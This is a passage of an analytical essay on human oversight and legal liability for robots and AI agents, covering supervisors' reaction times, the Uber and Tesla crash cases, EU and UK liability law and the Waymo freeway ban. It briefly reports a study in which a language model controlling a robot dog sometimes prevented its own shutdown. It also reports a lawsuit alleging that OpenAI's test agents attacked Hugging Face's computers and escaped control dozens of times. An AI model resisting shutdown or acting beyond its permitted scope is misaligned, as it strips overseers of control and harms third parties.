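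This shows that danger can keep growing after a human takes control. It doesn't show that the drivers made things worse, because brakes take time to work and nobody knows what the cars would have done by themselves. The drivers were also well placed to intervene. They sat in the car, and in about two thirds of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, they had started to act before the automation switched off. A technician who watches a robot through a camera has a narrower view and a delayed connection.

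### Reaction time and stopping distance

The hospital robot is much slower than a car, but it also has much less room. Suppose a man on crutches comes out of a doorway three metres in front of it. The distance the robot covers before it stops is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is its speed, $t$ is the time before the brakes engage, and $a$ is how hard it brakes. The first term is the distance it travels while someone or something reacts, and the second is the braking distance. Assume that the robot brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared, which is gentle enough not to spill its load.

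A laser scanner on the robot might react in 0.2 seconds. A technician already watching the robot might need 3 seconds, roughly the average takeover time for drivers plus 0.3 seconds for the video and the command to travel. A technician helping another robot might need 10 seconds to see the alert, switch screens and work out what is happening.

| Who or what stops the robot | Distance at 1.5 m/s (a brisk walk) | Distance at 0.5 m/s |
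|---|---|---|
| The robot's own scanner | 1.05 m | 0.18 m |
| A technician watching this robot | 5.25 m | 1.58 m |
| A technician busy with another robot | 15.75 m | 5.08 m |

At walking speed, only the scanner stops the robot before it reaches the man. When the attentive technician stops it, the robot travels more than two metres too far. It covers almost all of that stopping distance while the technician is reacting, so better brakes would hardly help. At the lower speed, the attentive technician stops the robot in time, but the busy one doesn't.

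By the same calculation, a robot that had to stop within three metres could go no faster than about 0.9 metres per second with an attentive technician, and just under 0.3 with a busy one. Even these limits are too high for technicians who react slowly. At 0.9 metres per second, a technician who took five seconds to react would stop the robot after almost five metres.

*Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Cummings and colleagues that relying on a remote operator to take over a fast vehicle within seconds is unsafe. That leaves remote takeover for vehicles that are travelling below 10 miles per hour or have already pulled over. The hospital robot never gets near 10 miles per hour, but a speed limit designed for roads may be far too high for a corridor. A suitable limit depends on how far the robot travels during the supervisor's reaction time compared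 with the free space in front of it.

Many problems develop more slowly than this. If the robot is heading for the wrong ward or has parked in front of a fire door, a technician who responds within a minute is usually quick enough. The stop button gives real control over these problems, even though it gives almost none over a collision three metres away.

### Several robots at once

The Machinery Regulation sets no limit on how many robots one person may supervise, and a hospital has a financial reason to assign many to each technician. *Attune* (2026), a paper on the attention of remote operators, describes operators as either watching the camera feeds continuously or waiting for the system to alert them to an exception. A technician with many robots has little choice but to wait for alerts.

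A technician who supervises several robots can quickly become overloaded. Suppose each robot needs help twice an hour, for 90 seconds each time. Ten robots then take up 30 minutes of every hour, so the technician will already be busy about half the time when a new alert arrives. Thirty robots would need 90 minutes of help per hour, which one person can't give.

Colley and colleagues tested smaller numbers of vehicles, asking 23 people to guide between one and four simulated self-driving vehicles through road works. All the requests arrived at once, and participants had two minutes to deal with them. They could handle several requests, but their performance declined, and pilot tests had already shown that four were very demanding. The setup was favourable because the vehicles avoided collisions by themselves and the simulation had no network delay.

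Supervising more robots increases workload and can make people less aware of what is going on, according to work by Wong and Seet reviewed in *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026). One response, a method called Fleet-DAgger, directs the supervisor's attention first to robots that have failed, are uncertain or face higher risks. But it assumes that people can switch between robots instantly, and the review concludes that timely intervention across a fleet of humanoids is still an unsolved problem.

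Another response is to share the work. In *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026), 20 people worked in pairs, one remote and one local, to help a humanoid nursing robot when it failed. Software assigned each failure to one of the two, who had to pause another task to deal with it. A hospital could similarly let a porter free a robot stuck behind a bed, so that the technician can deal with something more urgent.

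All such schemes depend on the robot to detect that it needs help. The American military's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, which Firlej and Taeihagh describe, contains a rule that depends on this too. A weapon that can't complete an attack in line with its operator's intentions should ask for further input or break off the attack. The rule is sensible when the machine can detect the mismatch. The late-braking robot couldn't, because every trip scored well on its own measure, so it would never have reached the top of anyone's queue.

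### What training can do

Training helps supervisors, especially at the start. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) reports that safety drivers in the vehicle had to intervene significantly less often as remote drivers gained experience, and that the first 200 kilometres mattered most. A hospital that gives supervisors only an hour's introduction would miss much of this benefit.

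Experience also changes when people choose to intervene. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated robot that sometimes got stuck while exploring tunnels. Each could intervene once per run. The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 people with moderate experience and the five with a lot. The more experienced participants knew the robot better and gave it time to solve the problem by itself.

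This patience is useful in a tunnel, where the worst outcome is usually a stranded robot. It could be harmful in a hospital, where a technician who has seen the robot find its way round a trolley many times may wait too long when the obstacle is a patient. The study had only five experienced participants, so it can't show how experts behave in general. But it suggests that supervisors need to practise on the failures that matter where they work, so a robotics expert who has never worked on a ward may be the wrong person to supervise a robot there.

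### Green's review of oversight policies

Critics questioned legal requirements for human oversight before the EU adopted Article 14. Ben Green, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022). Some restricted decisions made solely by a machine, while others required that officials be free to depart from the machine's advice or that their involvement be "meaningful".

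Green identified two flaws in the policies. They relied on people to oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggested that people mostly can't. This also created a false sense of security, because an agency could adopt a faulty system and point to the human who was supposed to catch its errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Yiling Chen tested such oversight by giving participants case files of defendants awaiting trial, with or without a computer's risk score. The score didn't make participants' decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them.

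Green doubted that training would solve the problem and proposed what he called institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and present evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the agency's justification and evidence. In Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he adds that oversight also fails because overseers have many cases to review and little time.

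Green's criticism applies to some of a robot supervisor's tasks more than others. A technician can see whether a robot is blocking a door, but an official who reviews a risk score has to judge a prediction and may never learn whether it was right. Deciding whether the robot treats patients acceptably is closer to the official's task, and the evidence against relying on one person's judgement is stronger there.

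His proposal would also put the burden of proof on the hospital or manufacturer. It would have to show, in tests with people like those who will do the job, that supervisors can intervene in time, and could not rely on a stop button and a job description as proof.

### Which requirements give real control

A legally required stop function gives people real control if the robot is slow enough for its surroundings or the problem leaves them time to think, but only the appearance of control if a supervisor has a second or two to prevent a collision. The stop must also work whatever the robot's software does. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model steering a robot dog sometimes prevented its own shutdown, though the cause is disputed. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes a similar result in software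 to unclear instructions. The Machinery Regulation already forbids control systems that prevent a machine from stopping, and the safest way to comply is probably a stop circuit that bypasses the software.

A duty to give supervisors a good view and timely alerts works if each supervisor has few enough robots to answer every alert promptly, and if most alerts are worth answering. The evidence doesn't support a single maximum number of robots per supervisor for all settings. In one simulation, performance declined with four simultaneous requests, but a technician could probably look after more than four robots if the robots seldom needed help and stopped safely while they waited. Legislators could require manufacturers to test how many robots a supervisor can handle and to state the number in the instructions. Without such a limit, a hospital's supervisory system can work as designed while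 all the staff are too busy to respond to it.

The power to **override the machine or not use it** gives supervisors real control if they can exercise it easily. Supervisors who must justify every stop, or whose managers count late deliveries, formally have this power but have good reasons not to use it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly describes oversight as a problem of organisational design first and of interfaces second. In the EU, this part of oversight depends largely on national workplace rules.

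Requirements that overseers **understand the system and know about automation bias** are the easiest to satisfy on paper, because a manufacturer can add a page to the manual and a hospital can show its staff a slide. The experiments suggest that such warnings are weak by themselves and that practice helps more. A hospital might occasionally stage a false "path clear" message to see whether anyone notices.

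Under these requirements, even an attentive technician would have missed the late braking, because each trip looked normal. Someone who compared a month of recordings might have seen that patients had begun to hurry. Reviewing the system as a whole in this way can cover many robots at once, but it detects harm to individuals late. It might have come too late for the man who broke his hip, but it could protect the next patient if the reviewer could make the manufacturer change the scoring rule.

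When a robot moves fast, the requirements that control it most reliably are those that don't need a supervisor to react, such as speed limits, protective sensors and restrictions on where the robot may go. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, these make the robot track the reasons of the people who set the limits. Supervision adds real control over slower problems if the workload is low and the supervisor has practised. A supervisor without the time or information to intervene controls very little, but may still be blamed after an accident.

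This supports part of the sceptical argument, because a law can require human oversight and still fail to restore control. But oversight fails because of slow reactions, divided attention and misplaced trust, which also affect people who supervise autopilots or read mammograms. Classifying the robot as something other than a product wouldn't make the technician react faster.

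## Whether the law can find someone to answer for what a robot does

After a robot injures someone, the law can try to compensate the victim, blame whoever deserves it, and prevent further accidents. Gless and Whalen-Bridge (2024), in *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law*, treat these as separate tasks. They expect criminal law, which mainly assigns blame, to do less to control robots than licensing and compensation rules.

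Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap, because sometimes nobody has enough control over such a machine to deserve blame for what it does. Even if he is right, a court might still make a company pay, and a regulator might still take the machine off the road. In each of the best-known cases so far, the authorities or the victims have found a person or company to pursue, though not always the one with the most control.

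### The safety driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to supervise the car and take over if necessary. According to the police, her phone was streaming a television programme. She looked up about a second before the crash.

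The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but can't punish anyone, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it couldn't predict her path. Uber's engineers hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians away from crossings. They had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking for automated driving, and Uber had recently cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

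Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks. A year later, an Arizona prosecutor announced that there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, which in Arizona means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of death or injury, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

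The company therefore paid, and its employee was held criminally responsible. Neither result required a new legal category for the car. But the engineers and managers who decided how the car would react to a pedestrian, and how many people would monitor the car, never had to defend those decisions in a criminal court.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a position like Vasquez's a "moral crumple zone". The nearest human takes the blame for an automated system's failure, despite having had only limited control over it. This protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Public accounts of both stressed the operators' mistakes more than the confusing systems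 they worked with.

Vasquez fits this description only in part. The NTSB thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe, so she had some control. It named her inattention as the probable cause. But it also found that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and had done too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. One can think she deserved her conviction and still find it odd that only she was held criminally responsible.

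Surgeons may face a similar problem. Gless and Whalen-Bridge describe research by Janneke de Snaijer, who concludes that Swiss law makes surgeons answer for surgical robots to an unreasonable degree. The law requires surgeons to use new technology that improves their work, but also holds them responsible if they trust it too much.

Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots I*, explain that American courts have generally held the airline, not the manufacturer, liable for accidents caused by an aircraft's autopilot. One reason is that pilots must monitor the autopilot and override it if it becomes unsafe. Another is that regulators examine autopilots so strictly that few of the remaining risks count as reasonably foreseeable. Holding an airline liable is easier to defend than making a test driver the only defendant, because an airline chooses its equipment and can insure itself.

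A legislature could move more of the blame to companies. Gless and Whalen-Bridge also describe Thomas Weigend's proposal to let courts punish a corporation for harm its robot causes, but only if people acting for the corporation were at least negligent in designing, programming or controlling the robot. Under such a rule, the NTSB's findings about Uber would have given a prosecutor plenty of evidence. Gless and Whalen-Bridge consider a harsher rule that would treat exposing people to an unpredictable robot as criminal negligence in itself. They doubt that this would be a good long-term solution, and prefer strict licensing of robots that learn.

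Treating a robot as an artefact rules out blaming the robot, but doesn't determine which of the people around it deserves the blame. Prosecutors find it much easier to prove what one driver did in the last five seconds than what a large engineering team should have done over the previous two years. The Tempe crash was not an example of Matthias's gap, though, because identifiable people had made the choices that left the car unable to respond safely to Herzberg.

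### A third of the fault

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed on its own but requires the driver to keep supervising. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using it in a Model S in Florida when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

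Angulo and the Benavides family sued Tesla under product liability law. They argued that Autopilot was defective, partly because Tesla let drivers use it on roads it wasn't designed for, and that Tesla hadn't warned drivers properly. Tesla blamed McGee alone and said he had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put 33% of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs.

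The jury valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million. Because Florida law divides damages according to fault, Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million against Tesla alone in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026).

A federal appeals court may still reduce the award. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to cancel it or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, as the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 reports in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). With Tesla's compensation at $43 million, that limit would lower the punitive damages to about $129 million. The attorneys general argue that excessive awards discourage useful innovation.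 A Florida bill to restrict punitive damages against makers of advanced driving systems stalled in March 2026, but its sponsor can introduce it again.

The verdict is important because it departs from the pattern in Tempe and in aviation. The driver had a duty to watch the machine and plainly failed, and the jury still used ordinary product law to hold the manufacturer liable for designing and selling it in a way that made that failure more likely. But Autopilot is a weak test of the responsibility gap, since nobody claimed that McGee's car had learned on its own to drive through stop signs.

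Most similar cases never reach a verdict. In September 2026, for example, Tesla settled a lawsuit over a driver who died when his car hit a parked fire engine, as Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*. The judge had found the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a fraud claim to go ahead, according to IT之家. The terms of the settlement are secret. Families may be glad to have the money without years of appeals, but a confidential settlement does little to establish who was to blame, and other manufacturers learn little from it.

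Evidence can also implicate the driver. After a Tesla crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, her family sued both the company and the driver, who said that Autopilot had been on (Stan (2026), *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the NTSB later found he had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. That finding doesn't automatically clear Tesla, as the Florida verdict shows. But without data from the car, a court would have had little evidence beyond the driver's account.

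### How product liability works

Product liability lets victims claim compensation from a producer without proving that anyone was careless. Under the EU's 1985 directive, a victim must prove the damage, a defect in the product, and a causal link between the two. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect.

The man who broke his hip hurrying out of the way of the late-braking hospital robot can easily prove his injury, but proving a defect is harder. The robot kept to its speed limit and safety distance, so he would have to show that a hospital robot that makes frail people hurry is less safe than they are entitled to expect. He would probably need an expert to analyse the robot's software, which the manufacturer holds.

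The manufacturer would also have a defence. Under the 1985 directive, a producer isn't liable if the defect probably didn't exist when the product was put into circulation, and this robot was sold months before it learned to brake late. If an online update from a separate company had caused the problem, that company could argue that software wasn't a product, because the old directive left this unclear.

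Bertolini and Episcopo (2021), in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, observe that people seldom sue over technologically advanced products because the damages are often too small to justify the cost. The 1985 directive has worked better for simple products and for very large losses, such as those caused by medicines. Someone with a €20,000 claim may therefore get little help from a liability rule, even if it identifies the right defendant.

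### What the EU's new directive changes

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces the old rules for products marketed from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems and software supplied online. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into a robot it sells is still liable for the robot.

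Several of the changes are especially relevant to the hospital robot. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after the sale, and the specific needs of the people the product is for. The manufacturer also can't escape liability on the grounds that the defect appeared later if the cause was still under its control, such as its software, its updates, or its failure to supply an update needed for safety. The parties may dispute whether the manufacturer still controls what a robot learns by itself in a corridor, but a manufacturer that can send the robot new software every month will find it hard to deny that it does.

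The directive also makes it easier to prove a claim. Once the injured man has presented enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. That could include the safety records that the Machinery Regulation will require the robot to keep, which the Regulation itself gives only to the authorities. The court must then presume that the robot was defective if any of the following is true:

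- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The robot broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during normal or reasonably foreseeable use.

None of these may help him, because the robot broke no specific rule and didn't obviously malfunction. Another provision is more useful. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for him to prove the defect or the causal link, but he shows that it is likely, the court must presume it. He might show, for example, that the robot's braking distance had shrunk steadily since it arrived and that other patients had complained, without having to explain how its neural network produced the change. The manufacturer can then try to disprove what the court has presumed.

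A manufacturer is still not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence is unlikely to protect the maker of the late-braking robot, since a few weeks of trials with patients on crutches would probably have revealed the problem. But it does protect manufacturers in the cases that worry Matthias most, in which everyone was careful and the machine still learned something dangerous that nobody could have found. Member states may abolish the defence, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the old directive. In countries that keep it, a victim in such a case could receive nothing unless another rule or an insurance scheme covered the loss.

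The directive covers injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover the hospital's loss if the robot crushes a scanner, because the hospital uses the scanner only for professional purposes.

### Late states and a withdrawn proposal

The directive doesn't bind manufacturers until member states write it into national law, which they must do by 9 December 2026. They were given two years, but some governments spent much of that time on drafts. Germany's justice ministry, for example, published its draft in September 2025.

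If a state misses the deadline, a victim can't rely on the directive against a private company. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as the wording allows, but they can't always read new duties, such as a duty to disclose evidence, into an old statute. The victim might then sue the state for its delay, but this is a poor substitute for suing the manufacturer. A robot that went on sale before the changeover remains under the 1985 rules, even if it injures someone in 2030.

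The new directive also has little bearing on the hospital, because it mainly covers the manufacturer, followed by importers and others in the supply chain. If the injured man thinks the hospital was careless in sending the robot through a busy corridor in the evening, he must sue under national law and usually prove fault. In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive for claims of this kind. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did.

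The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement among the legislators. Industry groups and some governments had argued that the AI Act and the new product rules were enough. The dispute was about how much a claimant should have to prove. It had little to do with whether AI is a tool, since both the proposal and the remaining rules place liability on people and companies.

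An expert group that advised the Commission in 2019 wanted to go further and make the operators of some risky technologies liable without fault. Its examples included AI-driven delivery robots in places where they might endanger others. Under that rule, the hospital would have had to pay the injured man even if it had chosen the corridor carefully. Bertolini and Episcopo accept that strict liability can be useful but criticise how the group decided when it should apply. They call "high risk" a vague threshold and note that a smart-home device that never moves can still burn down a house with guests inside.

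### Britain's answerable company

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with part of the problem by deciding in advance who answers for the driving. Before a car can count as self-driving, the government must authorise it, and an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, must take responsibility for how it drives. The car must drive at least as well as a careful and competent human driver.

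While such a car drives itself, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and can't be guilty of an offence, such as speeding or dangerous driving, that results from how the car drives. The user-in-charge is still responsible for matters like insurance, and must take over if the car asks in time. If there is no user-in-charge, as in a robotaxi, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. Regulators can fine companies, order them to fix problems, or withdraw their authorisation. A company also commits a crime if it gives regulators false safety information or withholds information they need.

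The Act is the most direct legal answer to Elish's moral crumple zone, but it wouldn't have protected Vasquez. It treats a car as driving itself only if nobody has to monitor it and be ready to intervene immediately, which was Vasquez's job. Test drivers and users of systems like Autopilot remain drivers in law. The Act's restrictions on misleading marketing may be more useful to them, since a company that sells a driver-assistance system in Britain won't be allowed to describe it as self-driving. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

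An earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim without waiting for experts to agree on whether the software was at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else who is liable.

Treating a robot as an artefact is enough to compensate the people it harms in most cases, provided that the law also makes claims affordable to prove and someone has the money to pay them. A difficulty remains when nobody could have discovered the defect, but legislators can solve it by requiring insurance, as Britain does for cars.

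### How liability affects precautions

The prospect of having to pay also influences what people do before an accident. Guerra and colleagues point out that robots are indifferent to threats of liability, so economists who study accidents compare liability rules by how they affect manufacturers, operators and potential victims. They usually want to minimise the combined cost of precautions and accidents.

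Under a negligence rule, an injurer pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Under strict liability, it pays for all the harm it causes, however careful it was. Suppose an injury like the broken hip costs €200,000, and the manufacturer of the hospital robot has three options. If it does nothing, each robot has a 2% chance of injuring someone each year. Better sensors cost €1,000 per robot per year and reduce the chance to 0.5%. For another €500, the manufacturer can also study how frail patients react and adjust the robot's behaviour, which reduces the chance to 0.1%. The expected harm is the chance of an injury multiplied by its cost.

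Suppose courts can easily see whether a robot has good sensors but can't tell how much research its manufacturer should have done. They therefore consider the manufacturer careful if it fits good sensors.

| Manufacturer's choice | Precautions | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Manufacturer's cost under negligence | Manufacturer's cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €0 | €4,000 | €4,000 | €4,000 | €4,000 |
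| Sensors | €1,000 | €1,000 | €2,000 | €1,000 | €2,000 |
| Sensors and research | €1,500 | €200 | €1,700 | €1,500 | €1,700 |

Under negligence, the manufacturer spends least by fitting the sensors and skipping the research, which would cost it €500 and save it nothing. Patients bear the remaining €1,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, the manufacturer does the research too, because this reduces its total cost from €2,000 to €1,700. Doing both is also the best result for society.

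The difference between negligence and strict liability depends on what courts can judge. If courts knew the research was worthwhile and required it, a manufacturer that fitted only the sensors would pay €2,000, and negligence would lead to the same precautions as strict liability. Strict liability is attractive for advanced robots because the manufacturer usually knows much more than a court about what other precautions it could try. Guerra and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has no data showing that a stretch of road is unusually slippery. A court would be unlikely to call that a design flaw, but the manufacturer might be able to build cars that warn one another.

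But strict liability gives the hospital less reason to keep the robot out of crowded corridors, because the manufacturer always pays. Guerra and colleagues therefore propose combining the two rules. Operators and victims would bear the cost of accidents that their own negligence causes, and the manufacturer would pay for accidents in which neither was negligent. In the example, the hospital would pay if it ignored an instruction to keep the robot off the geriatric ward, and the manufacturer would pay if everyone at the hospital had followed the instructions.

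The incentive to fit sensors also disappears if the defendant can't pay in full. If the manufacturer's loss per accident was limited to €50,000, for instance because the robot was an electronic person with its own small fund, the manufacturer would expect to pay €1,000 a year without the sensors. With them, it would pay €1,000 for the sensors plus an expected €250 for accidents, so it wouldn't fit them.

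Heavy liability could also keep useful robots off the market. Guerra and colleagues expect robots' errors to do society much less harm than human negligence does, so a rule that slows the adoption of robots could cause more accidents than it prevents. This might happen if a robot's price included all the harm it does, while a hospital that used porters paid only for the harm caused by their carelessness. But the argument holds only if the robots are safer than the people they replace, which somebody has to establish for each type of robot. The example above also depends on everyone knowing the odds, and the manufacturer of a new robot often doesn't know them.

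### Taking Waymo off the freeway

Regulators can act before anyone is injured and without deciding who is to blame. In the second week of November 2026, three driverless taxis belonging to Waymo, a sister company of Google, drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco. Another appeared to try to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit to bar its cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* quotes the department's finding that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working.

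California banned Waymo from its freeways after a series of incidents, and the order lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city where it offered them, although the order applied only in California, as Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other junctions where police direct traffic. The junction recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had already finished the software update for the junctions but was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*,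 2026). Each recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Waymo says nobody was hurt in the closed lanes.

A regulator took thousands of robots off one type of road within days, without anyone proving a defect or fault in court. Rules that the California DMV adopted in April 2026 let it restrict the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026)). Local emergency officials can also order cars out of an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. In more serious cases, the state can end driverless operation altogether. The California State Assembly records that Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors,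 lost both its driverless permits.

The same rules let police cite the company when a car with no driver commits a traffic offence. This closes a gap, but probably has less effect than a permit condition. Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, told ABC7 News in *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company. He sees some merit in the idea that counting citations could motivate a company by itself, but thinks what matters is what happens afterwards.

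Stopping the cars is easier than fixing them. Waymo had already recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June over construction zones, after 13 incidents in April and May (Curry (2026), in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). Waymo kept the cars off freeways for a time, but after they returned there were at least eleven more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. The federal regulator is also investigating whether an earlier software update, meant to make the cars wait behind stopped school buses, worked. Most of the recorded violations came after Waymo announced that fix, according to Claims Journal.

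Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, as Rivers notes. If that is true on freeways too, the ban could cause some crashes by sending passengers back to human drivers. But an average over many miles is a poor measure of the danger to a road worker in a closed lane. The DMV had good reason to restrict the activity that caused the problem and leave Waymo's city service running.

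Treating the cars as artefacts gave the DMV all the authority it needed for prevention, because their owner needs a permit, but this didn't provide the technical knowledge to make the cars recognise a closed lane.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns software agents rather than robots, but both raise the problem of machines acting in ways nobody directed. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the computers of another company, Hugging Face. On 16 November, the state's attorney general sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, but none of the agents.

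The state relies on two old and very general rules. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state alleges that OpenAI misled people about its safety measures. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and still chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

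This is close to Köhler's reply to Matthias. The state has to show only that people at OpenAI controlled the decision to take the risk, not that they controlled what the agents did. The state also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is true, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected the attack, although much depends on how serious those incidents were and when OpenAI learned of them.

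The court has not yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the state was singling out one company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That could be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it is a weak argument that the risk was unforeseeable.

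California wants court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. A court might count differently, for instance by the number of customers misled, but the orders are likely to matter more than the penalties.

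Florida has gone further in a separate suit about ChatGPT. Its June 2026 complaint includes claims of negligence and strict liability and names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)). If courts accepted such claims against executives, they would shift blame from the nearest employee to people higher in the company.

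California acted much more slowly against OpenAI than against Waymo. The DMV restricted Waymo's cars within days, before they had hurt anyone in a closed lane, because driverless cars need a permit that the state can change. OpenAI needed no such permit to test its agents, so the attorney general had to go to court. The attorney general did so four months after the attack and will have to prove the case before a judge orders any lasting change.

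## Whether guidelines and conscience change what developers build

Courts and regulators mostly deal with a robot after it is built. Guidelines and conscience can influence developers earlier, while they are still deciding what its software should reward, whom to test it on and which customers to serve. Step 5 of the sceptical argument leaves this work to developers' consciences, so it matters how often developers act on them. Most of the research is about software developers, only some of whom work on robots, and most of it records what people say they do or would do.

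### An experiment with a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, intends its code of ethics to guide ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether it does. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a fictional company as lead developer. A random half read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards, while the rest read that it rested on the ACM code and saw a short version of the code. All participants then chose one of two actions or "unsure" for each of the same 11 dilemmas.

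Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to how students or professionals responded to any dilemma. In one, a developer could copy company data onto a personal drive to work at home, or stay late at the office. About 84% of the professionals chose to stay late, whether or not they had seen the code. Another resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only when it detected an inspection. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 were willing to write software to evade a test, as were 21 of the 56 who hadn't.

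This doesn't prove that codes are useless. The comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a code with a general appeal to ethics, not with no appeal at all. The groups were also too small to reliably detect a modest effect. In a dilemma about the responsibility to report a problem, 71% of the professionals with the code chose a particular option, against 59% of those without it. That gap could be chance or a real effect. Several similar experiments in other occupations found fewer unethical choices when people had a code, while others found no difference.

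The participants also read the code only once, for a fictional company, and their answers had no consequences for them. A code might have more effect on a team that goes through it at every design review, and less on a developer with a deadline and an impatient manager.
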